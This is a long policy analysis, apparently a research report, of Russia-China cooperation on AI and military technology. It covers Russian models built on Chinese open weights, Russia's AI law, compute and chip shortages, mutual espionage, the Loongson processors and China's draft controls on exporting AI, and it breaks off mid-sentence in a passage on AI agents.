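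Sberbank still borrows Chinese designs. On 26 November 2026 it released GigaChat 4, an open-weight model with 708 billion parameters that uses a DeepSeek method for handling long texts. Faisal reports in *Russia's Sber Releases GigaChat 4* (2026) that GigaChat 4 scored 35 percent on a test of long programming tasks, while DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 74 percent. Russian customers therefore still have good reason to prefer a Chinese model for difficult work.

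### What counts as a Russian model

Russia's first federal AI law allows some of this borrowing. Putin signed it on 26 July 2026, and it took effect on 1 September. According to the Atlantic Council's *Russia wants to sell ‘sovereign AI’ abroad. Here’s what it’s really selling*, the law covers models with at least a billion parameters and creates two special categories, "sovereign" and "national".

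Sovereign and national models must both store data and generate answers in Russian-owned data centres inside Russia. They must also pass a government check that they comply with Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". A sovereign model must remain under a Russian developer's control throughout its life and be fully reproducible. A national model may include foreign components released under an open licence, as long as the Russian developer controls them. The detailed rules on which models qualify take effect in March 2027.

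A model like T-pro 2.0 could probably qualify as national but not as sovereign. T-Bank controls its copy of Qwen, but it could not repeat Qwen's original training because it lacks Alibaba's data and computers. Having models that qualify as national therefore does not protect Russia from falling behind if Chinese developers stop publishing new models.

Russia's rules on ordinary software also allowed foreign code for years. A 2015 law gave Russian software preference in state purchasing without limiting foreign open-source code, and the government only recently began to tighten the criteria. With AI, the government has openly accepted foreign components from the start, though in the less demanding of the two categories.

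Putin has set a stricter standard for defence, saying in November 2025 that the armed forces, the security services and public administration must use only sovereign AI developed in Russia. In mid-2026 he said that only three countries, including Russia, could develop their own AI for such sensitive work, according to Euronext. But Bondar points out that a March 2026 draft of the AI law exempted defence and security. If the final law kept that exemption, it does not stop a military developer from using Qwen.

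### Open-weight models on closed military networks

Russian developers adapt Qwen from China, Llama from the United States and Mistral from France for military use, according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*, another 2026 report by Bondar. They install the models on closed networks.

Running a model on a closed network avoids the main drawback of hosted access, because the documents never leave the network. Developers copy the weights to a local server and connect the model to a store of documents. When a user asks a question, a search program finds the relevant passages and the model writes an answer based on them. More than a third of Russian AI job advertisements mention this technique, called retrieval-augmented generation.

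The Russian army could use such a system for paperwork. Commanders spend more than 55 percent of their planning time writing, presenting and approving documents. A model that found old orders and drafted new ones could give them more time for decisions, even if it were never used to choose targets.

There is little evidence that the Russian armed forces regularly use Chinese language models. CSIS draws many of its conclusions about language models from the civilian job market, where start-ups and research groups favour Qwen, DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral, and it expects the military to take its tools from the civilian sector. It found no certified system for analysing military texts in operational use, and no public evidence of formal partnerships between the large Russian technology companies and the defence ministry. Russian specialists rate the country's military text analysis at 1–3 on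 a nine-point scale of technical maturity, which means early research, and its image and sound recognition at 6–9.

Image recognition also depends less on Chinese models. The Russian military began systematically collecting drone footage and strike results in 2025, partly to train AI. Russian arms makers can build recognition software with Platform-GNS, a free Russian toolkit. Its developers planned to add support for large language models in 2025–2026, which could make it easier for arms makers to use Qwen, but they could equally choose a Western or Russian model. China's open models give Russian military developers more and often better options, but they would still have others to use if China had released none.

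### The hackers who used Qwen

The best-documented use of a Chinese language model by a Russian military organisation is in hacking. Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, described the case on 17 July 2025 in *UAC-0001 cyberattacks on the security and defense sector using the LAMEHUG software*. The LAMEHUG malware used a large language model during attacks on the Ukrainian authorities.

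*APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* (2025), a later notice from the team's parent agency, SSSCIP, linked the attacks with "moderate confidence" to APT28, a hacking group run by Russian special services. The notice does not name the language model, but Mishcon de Reya's *Russian "LameHug" malware uses GenAI to automate attacks* (2025) identifies it as Qwen2.5-Coder, which the malware reached through Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models.

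Alibaba made the model, but the hackers accessed it through Hugging Face, an American company. They didn't need approval from Alibaba or the Chinese government, and Hugging Face was better placed than either to stop them. The case is evidence that Russian hackers found a Chinese model useful, but not that China helped them.

KCSI, an intelligence research centre at King's College London, sees the case as a sign that Russia cannot develop equivalent AI itself. That conclusion goes further than the evidence, because the version of Qwen it names has 32 billion parameters, the same as T-pro 2.0. T-Bank runs T-pro 2.0 on a single H100, so a military intelligence agency could probably have run Qwen on its own hardware. The hackers may have found a public service more convenient. KCSI also cites reports from Google and OpenAI that Russian state hackers have used Gemini and ChatGPT, so they do not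 depend only on Chinese models. It dates the discovery to 2024, but it was made in 2025.

### Why downloading the weights is not enough

To run a model, a computer first has to load its weights into the memory of its AI chips. The amount of memory depends on the number of parameters and on how many bits, the ones and zeros of computer storage, the file uses for each:

memory in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

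The calculation divides by eight because a byte has eight bits. A model with a trillion parameters stored at four bits each needs 500 billion bytes, or about 500 gigabytes. Using fewer bits saves memory but can make the model less accurate.

The table applies the formula to two Russian models and to this example. An H100 of the usual type has 80 gigabytes of memory.

| Model | Parameters | Bits per parameter | Memory for weights | Fewest H100s that can hold them |
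|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-pro 2.0 | 32 billion | 16 | 64 GB | 1 |
| Example of a very large model | 1 trillion | 4 | 500 GB | 7 |
| GigaChat 4, compact version | 708 billion | 8 | 708 GB | 9 |
| GigaChat 4, full version | 708 billion | 16 | 1,416 GB | 18 |

In practice a model needs more chips than this, because it also needs working memory for the text it is processing and generating. The compact version of GigaChat 4 needs 16 H100s, which together have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, and the full version needs 32. GigaChat 4 uses only 41 billion of its 708 billion parameters to produce each token, which saves a lot of calculation, but all of them have to be in memory because the next token may require different ones.

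A bank, a ministry or a hacking unit could obtain 16 chips. Serving an army is much harder, because each user takes up working memory and computing power. T-Bank's public demonstration of a 32-billion-parameter model supports about 20 simultaneous users per H100. At that rate, 10,000 officers using the model at once would need 500 chips. They would need fewer if the army accepted slower answers, and many more for a model the size of GigaChat 4.

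Training a successor from scratch takes even more computing power. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active parameter for every token of training text. At that rate, training a model with 41 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take about 2.6 million chip-hours, assuming each H100 performs 400 trillion useful operations per second. The 32 chips that T-Bank used for its nine-hour training step would need about nine years, while 2,000 chips would finish in under two months.

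This calculation covers only the final training run, but developers also run many experiments beforehand to decide what to train. Sberbank's chief executive, German Gref, said in September 2026 that the winner in AI is now whoever can run many experiments in parallel, which takes a lot of computing power. He estimated that Russian models were about six months behind Chinese ones and feared that the gap would persist, the Moscow radio station Govorit Moskva (2026) reported.

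Gref blamed the gap mainly on Russia's limited computing capacity. He also said Chinese companies faced no such limit, according to Kommersant (2026). That claim is hard to reconcile with DeepSeek's complaints to its investors that it is short of computing capacity, but Chinese developers clearly have far more chips than Sberbank.

### Russia's shortage of chips

Russia's imports of graphics processors and other AI chips were 84 percent lower in 2024 than before the full-scale invasion, according to Wall Street Journal figures cited by the Atlantic Council. The count leaves out some shipments through third countries, so the real fall was probably smaller. KSE found that Russia's total imports of microelectronics have stayed above their pre-war level once unrecorded trade is included, which also suggests a smaller fall, although most of those parts are not AI chips. A trader can hide a few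 $249 drone modules among ordinary electronics much more easily than the thousands of expensive processors that a large data centre needs.

CNews (2026) also reports that the average cost of deploying a leading language model in Russia almost tripled in a year, from 13.7 million roubles to 38.8 million, or about $460,000. The estimate comes from MTS's cloud business, which benefits if customers think running their own models is too expensive. Part of the increase may come from newer models being larger.

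Russia is also short of data centres, so buying chips would not solve the whole problem. By late 2024, large banks were having trouble finding sites in Moscow and St Petersburg, and finding land for a 60-megawatt centre could take up to three years.

The Russian government wants to increase the country's computing capacity from 0.073 exaflops to one exaflop (a billion billion operations per second) by 2030. That would take about 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips if the government measures capacity at the precision developers often use to train AI, or roughly 15,000 at the higher precision used for scientific supercomputers. Either would be a modest goal for a country that wanted to compete at the frontier of AI.

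Russia cannot make suitable chips itself. Before the war, Russian companies designed processors and had them made in Taiwan, which banned exports of modern processors to Russia in 2022. Russia then explored production in China, but according to The Russia Program, Chinese manufacturers were unwilling because they feared American secondary sanctions.

Sberbank has therefore tried to buy chips that Chinese companies design for themselves. During Putin's visit to China in May 2026, Gref told Russian state television that he hoped to use Chinese chips for GigaChat. Reuters' *Sberbank seeks Chinese chips to power Russia’s GigaChat AI model* (2026) noted that Sberbank would have to compete for them with ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba.

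Huawei's Ascend 950PR is mainly for running models, and the company did not expect to ship the 950DT, the training version, until the last quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. A delivery of 950PRs would help Sberbank serve more customers but do less to help it train the next GigaChat.

There is no public confirmation that China supplied any chips after Gref's request. A sale would have a precedent, since Sberbank already had some Chinese chips alongside its Western ones, and both sides would have reason to keep it quiet. When Sberbank released GigaChat 4 six months later, the published hardware requirements were still for Nvidia's H100. Those requirements may only reflect what most outside users have, but they don't indicate that Sberbank has switched to Chinese chips.

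## What have the partners refused, restricted or stolen from each other?

China has committed almost all the known theft of military technology between the two countries, by copying Russian weapons, recruiting scientists and hacking computers. Refusals have come from both sides. In 1959 Moscow broke a promise to give China a sample atomic bomb, and since 2022 Chinese chip factories have been unwilling to make Russian processors. Few of these cases involve AI, and in none of them is China known to have refused to share military AI software.

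### The atomic bomb that Moscow promised

The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev at first hesitated to share nuclear technology with China. A Chinese bomb could have eroded Soviet military superiority among the communist countries, according to the Wilson Center's *Sino-Soviet Nuclear Relations*. In 1954 Khrushchev agreed to help China with nuclear energy. *Between aid and restriction*, by the historians Shen and Xia, argues that he did so only because he needed Mao Zedong's support in a power struggle at home.

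In the spring of 1957, Khrushchev decided to give China the technology for an atomic bomb. Soviet nuclear scientists arrived in May, and the two governments reached a formal agreement in October, according to the Wilson Center. But Moscow forbade its defence ministry to show the Chinese working models of atomic weapons. It also refused to discuss nuclear-powered ships for China's navy, officially because it was already helping with the bomb.

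China then asked for a sample bomb and technical data, but Moscow refused on 20 June 1959. The Soviet Central Committee's *Letter to the Central Committee of the Chinese Communist Party* (1959) explained that sending them could harm the socialist countries' efforts at arms reduction talks in Geneva. The Committee offered protection instead, saying that if war broke out, the Soviet Union would use its own nuclear weapons against anyone who attacked a socialist country.

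Shen and Xia explain the Soviet refusal differently. China's shelling of Taiwan-held islands in 1958 had unnerved the Soviet leaders, and Khrushchev needed Mao less because he had secured his position at home by 1959. The Geneva talks were real, but the Soviet government probably cited them because they were the most polite reason it had for refusing an ally.

The last Soviet nuclear advisers had left China by August 1960. Shen and Xia write that Soviet help had by then given China a comprehensive nuclear industry, and that the withdrawal came far too late to stop China's first nuclear test in October 1964. Moscow withheld a finished weapon, but it had already given China much of what it needed to build one. Soviet aid had also grown while Khrushchev depended on Mao and shrunk once he no longer did.

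### Copied fighters, and what Russia sold anyway

Russia's oldest complaint since the Soviet collapse is that China copies its weapons. China copied the Su-27 fighter and the S-300 missile, among others, and Hart and colleagues write that it frequently broke agreements with Russian suppliers in the process. In 2019 the Russian arms conglomerate Rostec made a rare public complaint, accusing China of copying aircraft engines, Sukhoi planes, carrier-based jets and several air defence systems.

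Rostec also reported 500 unauthorised copies over 17 years. CSIS's *The Changing Nature and Implications of Russian Military Transfers to China*, from around 2020, attributes all of them to China. Hart and colleagues do not, and the total may include copies made elsewhere.

Between 2006 and 2014, Russia's arms sales to China averaged just over $600 million a year, and the two countries agreed on no major new weapons deals. One cause was Russian anger about China copying its weapons. Another was that Chinese factories could by then make much of what China had once imported.

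Putin and Xi decided in 2012 to revive the arms trade, and Western sanctions over Crimea gave Russia a strong reason to compromise. Under contracts that CSIS dates to 2015, Russia sold China its best fighter, the Su-35, and its best air defence system, the S-400. CSIS values the contracts at $5 billion and The Cipher Brief at about $7 billion. In return, China signed new intellectual property agreements and promised to buy in larger quantities, which CSIS considers modest concessions. China had therefore lost some years of access by copying Russian weapons, but Russia returned to the trade once it needed Chinese support.

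Russia had still declined to transfer its RD-180 rocket engine, and CSIS expected it to refuse the Iskander ballistic missile too. It did not sell China strategic bombers, land-attack missiles or ground combat systems, and it kept the best versions of its main weapons for its own forces. CSIS attributes these limits partly to Russia's fear that China would copy the technology and partly to its fear that China might one day be an enemy. An army invading Siberia would have much more use for tanks and bombers than for air defences. The weaker export versions are less clear evidence of distrust, because arms exporters often sell such versions to close friends as well.

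Russia has since relaxed some of this restraint. The leaked contract of October 2024 includes infantry fighting vehicles for Chinese paratroopers, though a few dozen light vehicles pose little threat to Russia. The joint air defence project, if it is still going, would expose Russian technology newer than the S-400 to China.

### The leaked counter-intelligence plan

In June 2025 The New York Times reported on an internal planning document from the Federal Security Service (FSB), Russia's domestic security agency, that calls China "the enemy". The document describes Entente-4, a counter-intelligence programme against Chinese spying, according to the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR, 2025). The newspaper reported that the FSB approved the programme three days before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022.

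The FSB officers wrote that China was trying to recruit Russian spies and obtain military technology, sometimes by luring dissatisfied scientists. They also thought that Chinese intelligence was using mining companies and university research centres as cover in the Arctic, and that Chinese academics were preparing the ground for territorial claims. Their document is eight pages long and undated, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Russia's FSB calls China the enemy*.

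The document's origin is unclear. The New York Times got it from a cybercrime group called Ares Leaks, and International Intrigue's *China Spying on Russia?* points out that the group could have got it from a hack, a disgruntled Russian or Western spies. The Times reported that six Western intelligence agencies judged it authentic. Those agencies were in a good position to know, but their governments also benefit from publicity about a rift between Moscow and Beijing.

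Even if genuine, the document would show only what one FSB unit thought. That unit's job is to catch foreign spies, and it may call any service it works against an "enemy". In the same month, Russia's defence minister, Andrei Belousov, said relations with China were at an unprecedentedly high level. Both statements can be sincere, since governments often work closely with countries that spy on them.

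In the passage most relevant to military AI, the FSB officers wrote that China was spying on Russian operations in Ukraine to learn about Western weapons and methods of warfare, according to NDTV's *Amid Putin-Xi Bonhomie, Russian Intelligence Cautious Of "Enemy" China*. That information is close to the combat experience that Li Rong of China's Academy of Military Sciences asked Russia to share in exchange for Chinese AI. If China was stealing such information, Russia was probably not sharing everything China wanted. China could also have been checking whether what it received was complete.

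### Hackers and recruited insiders

Chinese hackers have also attacked Russian government agencies and defence companies to obtain military secrets. The attacks became especially frequent in May 2022, three months after the invasion, according to Komersant Ukrainian's *NYT* (2025), which summarises another New York Times article. The New York Times relied on cybersecurity experts and the same FSB document, so its two reports are not fully independent.

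Experts usually attribute a hack by looking at the attackers' tools, servers and choice of targets, but a careful attacker can imitate another group's tools. Still, few others seem to have had both the skill to pose as Chinese hackers and a reason to do so against Russian defence companies, though a Western agency might have. The timing is easy to explain, because Russian forces had begun fighting an army with Western weapons, and China might one day face those weapons too.

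Hart and colleagues count at least 21 cases in about two decades in which China used espionage or hacking to steal Russian military technology. In 2004 alone, Russian courts convicted seven people in three cases involving aircraft and satellite technology. In four incidents between 2021 and 2023, Russian researchers passed sensitive aerospace and laser research to China. Most cases involved only one or two people.

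The true number could be higher, because spies who aren't caught aren't counted and hacked companies rarely disclose the breach. It could also be lower, because Russian courts may have convicted people who gave China nothing secret.

### Scientists convicted of treason

In September 2024 a Russian court sentenced Alexander Shiplyuk to 15 years in prison for treason. He had directed the Khristianovich Institute in Novosibirsk, where researchers study flight at many times the speed of sound. Investigators alleged that he had shared classified material at a scientific conference in China in 2017, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Russia jails hypersonic scientist for 15 years for treason* (2024). Shiplyuk insisted the information was publicly available online and reportedly refused a plea deal. According to The Moscow Times' *Russian Hypersonic Flight Scientist Jailed 15 Years for Treason*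 (2024), the court held the trial behind closed doors, so outsiders cannot tell who was right.

The link to China is doubtful in the other hypersonics cases, though news reports often present them as Chinese espionage too. Anatoly Maslov, from the same institute, was sentenced to 14 years in May 2024. Pesquisa FAPESP's *Open letter defends Russian scientists arrested for treason* says he was accused of giving secrets to China, while The Namibian's *Russia jails hypersonic missile scientist for 14 years for treason* names Germany. The second account appeared after his conviction and is probably more reliable.

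Meduza's *Russia sentences 2 hypersonic researchers to 12.5 years in prison* (2026) reports that a Novosibirsk court sentenced Valery Zvegintsev and Vladislav Galkin to 12.5 years in prison each on 5 May 2026. Prosecutors had charged them over an article on gas dynamics in a foreign journal, according to Militarnyi's *In Russia, Developers of Hypersonic Missiles Convicted of Treason*, which does not connect the article to China.

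Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Hypersonic paranoia* (2024) counted 11 hypersonics specialists convicted of treason since 2015. The Insider also counted 11, but these were arrests, including those of Zvegintsev and Galkin, who were convicted two years later. The earlier count may have mixed arrests with convictions.

The FSB may have pursued these scientists simply because they are easy to convict. Eight of the 11 were between 63 and 79 years old when arrested, and The Insider suggests that elderly scientists are easy to pressure. Another hypersonics scientist, Alexander Kuranov, reportedly got a shorter sentence of seven years for testifying against Maslov, which gave him a reason to say what prosecutors wanted. Treason convictions of all kinds have risen since 2014. In 2018 the Russian lawyers' group Team 29 counted 17 secrets cases linked to China over two decades and 18 linked to the United States,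 according to CSIS.

The convictions can discourage cooperation even if the defendants were innocent. A Russian scientist who meets Chinese colleagues cannot rule out that the FSB will later treat an old conference talk as treason. Working on drone automation seems less dangerous. Evgeny Neretin of the Moscow Aviation Institute has published papers on air combat software under his own name, with funding from Chinese defence laboratories. Either Moscow considers that research less secret than hypersonics or it has approved the partnership.

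### The Loongson processors

The best-known Chinese refusal concerns Loongson processors, which do the same job in ordinary computers as Intel and AMD chips. China also uses them in satellites and its arms industry. Russian arms makers had been testing them as a replacement for American chips. On 13 December 2022 the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that Beijing had banned their export to Russia because of their strategic importance to China's military. RFE/RL's *China Bans Exports Of Loongson Military Grade Processors To Russia* attributes this explanation to a source close to the Russian government.

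It is not certain that China ever formally banned the export of Loongson processors to Russia. Thubron, in *China bans export of its Loongson CPUs to Russia*, noted that the ban also covered other countries and had not officially taken effect. *China's Loongson Now Officially Blacklisted By US* treats the ban as something China had announced, but the original report relied on anonymous Russian sources. Thubron also suggested a more ordinary motive, that China may have wanted to keep the processors for its own use because foreign controls on chipmaking equipment threatened its supply.

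China's apparent refusal in 2022 to supply Loongson processors to Russia did not last. In 2023 the US government put Loongson on a trade blacklist and accused it of acquiring American technology for the Chinese armed forces. By October the Russian company Norsi-Trans was planning computers, servers and storage systems with Loongson processors. Market participants quoted in www1.ru's *Chinese Loongson processors will appear in Russian laptops* (2023) thought the American sanctions had led the Chinese side to allow the imports.

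In March 2026 a Russian company called Tramplin Electronics showed its first Irtysh processors, which it presents as a Russian development of a licensed Chinese design. Tom's Hardware's *11-month old Russian outfit claims it has developed 16-core and 32-core chips* found that their numerical specifications were identical to those of two Loongson models. Tramplin had existed for less than a year, far too short a time to design a processor, so the chips are very probably Loongson products relabelled in Cyrillic.

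Tramplin's chief executive, Anatoly Korsakov, told ComNews in September 2026 that the company was delivering its first production batches to customers. It had also agreed with a Moscow university and a Russian chip company to package the processors in Russia, which means mounting the finished silicon on a base and sealing it under a lid. No Russian company has publicly shown that it can mass-produce packaging for a similarly complex processor. Success would move packaging to Russia but would not enable it to make the silicon.

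By April 2026, Russian officials were the reluctant side. The industry ministry reportedly questioned whether Russia's Irtysh processor really differed from Loongson's products, according to Frontier India's *China’s LoongArch Vulnerability Raises Questions Over Russia’s Irtysh Processors*. The ministry had also called the Chinese chips a threat to national security, according to CNews' *Разработчик процессора «Иртыш» получил разрешение на продажу китайских серверов Loongson в России* (2026). Protecting Russia's own processor makers would be another reason to object. Tramplin, the Irtysh's developer, still obtained the certificates it needs to sell complete Loongson servers in the Eurasian Economic Union, a trade bloc that includes Russia.

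### Chip factories and finished weapons

Russian companies that design their own processors have been less successful. Since February 2022 the United States has banned exports to Russia of chips made with American equipment or intellectual property, and it can impose secondary sanctions on foreign factories that break the ban. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2023), US commerce secretary Gina Raimondo threatened in March 2022 to essentially shut down SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer. The threat was credible because SMIC depended on American technology.

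Chinese chipmakers were unwilling to replace the Taiwanese manufacturers that Russian designers could no longer use, most likely because they feared such penalties. Some may also have preferred to use scarce capacity for larger Chinese orders. As a result, Russia can buy a Chinese-designed processor more easily than it can get a Chinese factory to make a Russian-designed one.

China does not openly supply Russia with complete weapons, but this restraint is partly a matter of appearances, because Beijing allows companies to help Russia make its own. Near Khabarovsk in eastern Russia, the Aero-HIT factory makes large numbers of Veles attack drones, which are based on a model from the Chinese company Autel. The Cipher Brief reports that Aero-HIT builds them with Chinese cooperation. The Garpiya drone is a similar case. Russia may also prefer this arrangement, because its own factories can adapt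 a drone in weeks without waiting for a foreign supplier.

Maggard argues that China ultimately needs Western markets, capital and technology more than it needs Russia. He also judges that Beijing limits weapons cooperation that does not serve its own technological ambitions, which fits the processor cases well. Selling Loongson chips spreads a Chinese standard and makes Russian software companies write for it, whereas making chips for Russian designers would help a rival design and put SMIC at risk. But this judgement is inferred from what China has and has not supplied, and China may have shared things that do not appear in trade records.

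### Why they hold back

Chinese restraint could stem from fear of secondary sanctions, fear of leaks, a wish to protect a commercial lead or a wish to keep leverage over Russia. Each of these motives can produce the same refusal today, but they suggest different Chinese behavior if circumstances changed.

| Motive | If the West lifted its sanctions on Russia | If China went to war with the United States |
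|---|---|---|
| Fear of secondary sanctions | Chinese companies would quickly start selling openly | China would have little left to lose and would share much more |
| Fear of leaks | Little would change | China would guard the systems it was fighting with even more closely |
| Protection of a commercial lead | China would sell more finished products but still keep the designs | Profit would matter less, so China might share some designs |
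| Wish to keep leverage | China would sell more to compete with Western suppliers, but in forms it could cut off | China would give Russia what it needed in instalments |

If the war spread in Europe while China stayed out of it, the first motive would have the opposite effect. The West would probably threaten Chinese banks and companies more severely, and they would become more cautious.

Loongson's exports to Russia apparently resumed soon after the United States blacklisted the company, which left it with much less to lose by dealing with Russia. That is what one would expect if it had held back out of fear of sanctions. Russian companies were also selling a newer Loongson generation in 2026, which would be surprising if Beijing had mainly feared for its military secrets. This evidence is imperfect, because chip supplies may have improved in the meantime and the 2022 ban may never have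 been formal. It still suggests that protecting military secrets, the reason given to Kommersant, was not the main one.

Fear of leaks is a more plausible reason for withholding military software. If Ukraine recovered a drone running a Chinese recognition program, American engineers could soon study the program and work out how to deceive Chinese weapons. China would still have this worry after the sanctions ended, and it would be strongest during a war over Taiwan. It also gives China a reason to prefer sending parts that anyone can already buy.

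Commercial motives are a better explanation for the high prices Russian buyers pay than for the refusals. Russia's dependence gives Beijing some leverage, but there is no good evidence that Beijing has held back a particular technology to preserve that leverage.

Russia's own restraint has partly different causes. The two countries share a border of more than 4,000 km, and Russian planners have to consider that China could become an enemy. Lifting Western sanctions would not change that. It might even make Moscow more careful, because Russia relaxed its rules on arms sales to China after 2014 largely to gain a partner against Western pressure.

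### Has distrust slowed cooperation?

Many analysts think the friction matters little. Since 2022, while the FSB was running its programme against Chinese spies, the two countries have traded more sensitive goods, written more joint papers on drones and trained each other's soldiers. Maggard finds that exchanges in industry and science have expanded while Russian arms exports to China have fallen. In *Chinese Espionage Against Russia*, the private intelligence firm Grey Dynamics expects Chinese spying to increase over the next five years but to do little damage to the partnership, because both sides gain too much from it.

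Closer ties can themselves lead to espionage cases. CSIS attributes part of the rise in such cases to the Kremlin's turn towards China after 2014, which brought more Russian and Chinese specialists together. For China, theft also serves the same purpose as cooperation. *The Sino-Russian partnership* (2026), from the Australian research institute ASPI, says that Russian technology and experience sped up China's military modernisation, and that Russia sometimes provided them involuntarily.

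*Russian-Chinese Military Cooperation* (May 2023), by the American research organisation CNA, however, concluded that cooperation on military technology had levelled off since 2019. It attributed this to Western sanctions and China's growing ability to make its own weapons, neither of which is a sign of distrust. The study came too early to capture much of the wartime growth. CEPA (2026) also warned against exaggerating the alignment, pointing to the muted Russian and Chinese reactions to American military interventions in Venezuela and Iran.

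Optimists about the partnership are right that distrust has not reduced how much the two countries exchange overall, but it seems to have affected what they exchange. Most of the growth has been in things that expose few secrets, such as commercial parts, basic drone training and papers that anyone can read. The air defence project is the main exception, and Russia is taking the larger risk in it.

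### The cases that matter for AI

Chinese factories' refusal to make Russian processors affects AI most directly, because a lack of compute is the main limit on Russia's models. The refusal also suggests that this obstacle could disappear quickly if the threat of secondary sanctions did. The Loongson case matters less, because the 32-core Irtysh would be a poor choice for training a large model. Tom's Hardware gives it a peak of about 1.6 trillion calculations per second, while an H100 can perform hundreds of trillions in training, although the two figures may refer to different levels of precision.

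Chinese spying on the war in Ukraine also matters for AI, because Chinese developers of recognition software lack recordings of real combat. T2COM (2025) found that China was closely observing how Russia and Ukraine used AI-enabled weapons, particularly drone swarms. China can do some of this without theft, because both armies publish a great deal of drone footage, but the unpublished recordings, including those of failed attacks, would be more useful.

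The other cases concern older technology, and applying them to AI takes some care because weapons are slow to copy. China has been able to study Russian jet engines since the 1990s, yet jet engines still made up over 37 percent of its arms imports between 2016 and 2025, and 88 percent of those engines came from Russia. This difficulty protected Russia for decades, because it could sell an engine without giving away the ability to make one. Model weights lack this protection, because a stolen copy works exactly as well as the original and the thief can make another in minutes.

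## What does China let its AI developers send abroad?

Chinese developers can sell foreigners access to their best models over the internet, and they can still publish model weights. But since 16 October 2026, they have had to register before sending certain advanced AI technology abroad. The government has also proposed banning some of these exports and requiring licences for others. The proposal names no country, so as written it would treat Russia like any other.

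### Why China wants its models to spread

China's shortage of compute is one reason to publish weights. When customers run a model on their own chips, the developer can keep more of its chips for training the next one. Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Chinese companies struggle to serve customers and train new models at the same time. They can't simply spend more to solve the problem, either. The four largest American technology companies spent at least $350 billion on AI in 2025, while their Chinese counterparts spent less than $40 billion, according to Cheung and Wang.

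Open weights also help Chinese chipmakers, who can adapt their products to a popular model without its developer's cooperation. They are still far behind Nvidia. According to the unconfirmed minutes of DeepSeek's investor meeting, it takes four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia.

The third reason is influence abroad. In July 2026, 29 countries founded the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, which is meant to help developing countries catch up in AI. Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor, argues that countries that adopt Chinese models will naturally accept the technical standards that come with them. That does not seem to be happening in Russia so far, where companies use Qwen and DeepSeek heavily but a new AI law sets Russian conditions for the models it favours.

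Companies also have commercial reasons to publish their models or keep them closed. Li Zixuan, a product director at Zhipu, said the company kept its main model closed in 2024 but changed its mind after DeepSeek became famous by publishing its own. He also said American customers do not trust services hosted by Chinese companies, so Zhipu has to publish its models to enter that market. Chinese media reported that Alibaba's engineers wanted to publish everything, while its managers gave more weight to income from hosted access.

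Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights in July. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, wrote that he was surprised Beijing still allowed this. Webster reasons that Chinese officials could have stopped the release by legal or other means, so they did not consider the risk unacceptable. That is probably right, but they may also have hesitated to block a prominent release before they had agreed on any rules.

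### The July talks and the three-tier proposal

On 7 July 2026 Reuters reported that China's Ministry of Commerce had held meetings over the previous month with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai (Zhipu's international name) about limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models. The report, carried by The Straits Times as *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), relies on three unnamed people familiar with the talks.

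The talks covered closed and open models, including some not yet released. One source said officials had also discussed making the leak or theft of AI technology a national security offence and restricting who could invest in AI start-ups. The scope was still undecided, and two sources said the limits might apply only to future models.

Events in the United States had made Chinese officials more anxious. Two of the sources said the officials feared that Washington would use Mythos, an Anthropic model for cybersecurity specialists, to exploit weaknesses in Chinese software. In June the US government had also ordered Anthropic to deny foreigners access to its most advanced models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it had to switch the models off worldwide for a time.

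Reuters suggested that a roundtable of Chinese legal experts in May might offer a clue to Beijing's plans. There Chen Bing of Nankai University had proposed three tiers of control:

1. Developers of basic, general-purpose open models would only have to file some information with a regulator.
2. Frontier models and other strategic technology would face export controls and a security review.
3. Developers would not publish core technology that affects national security, or would do so only within strict limits. In practice, most of it would stay in China.

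Chen's scheme was one scholar's proposal, but a branch of China's highest court organised the roundtable. By late July Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV, was explaining the same logic to the public. Another scholar, Huang Li, wanted a list of models that nobody would be allowed to publish, such as those whose weights would help someone make chemical weapons.

In a speech at Shanghai's World AI Conference on 17 July, Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source but also for keeping AI secure and controllable. Webster reads this as a sign that the government had not yet decided how to balance the two.

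### What the October draft covers

On 16 October the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology published a draft that would add 40 technologies to China's catalogue of export bans and restrictions. The Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) counts 23 AI technologies among them, in four groups: large models, agents (AI systems that plan and carry out tasks by themselves), computing clusters and information processing. The other 17 concern medicine and solar power.

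The catalogue has two parts. According to CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export [July 2025]* (2025), companies may not export technologies in the first part under any circumstances, while those in the second face restrictions. A company can apply for a licence to export restricted technologies. The draft would ban the export of 14 of the 40 technologies and restrict the other 26, according to Xinhua, China's state news agency.

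The journalist Rong Zhihui (荣智慧, 2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, describes the thresholds for large models. The draft would restrict the core technology of a model that meets any one of three conditions:

- Its training took at least 10²⁶ operations.
- It has at least two trillion parameters.
- It is among the ten most capable models in the world.

The first threshold is high for companies that are short of compute. Training a model with 41 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens, for example, takes about 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations, which is about 3.7% of the threshold. Many Chinese models will therefore probably reach one of the other two first. Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all have more than two trillion parameters. DeepSeek V4 Pro has only 1.6 trillion, but Rong Zhihui places it in the world's top ten.

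It is unclear which ranking would decide the top ten. The choice could matter a great deal, because a model's position depends on the test. Kimi K3, for example, had very different results in coding and hacking.

Whatever a model's size, the draft would also restrict its export if it was trained on "important data" and ban its export if it was trained on "core data", the most sensitive category in Chinese data law.

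The entries on agents matter most for weapons. Wallstreetcn's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026) quotes a proposed ban on high-performance agents built only or mainly for sensitive uses such as defence, critical infrastructure and core government work. There are two ways for an agent to count as high-performance. One is to be very good at planning, at working with other agents or at using software tools. The other requires all of the following:

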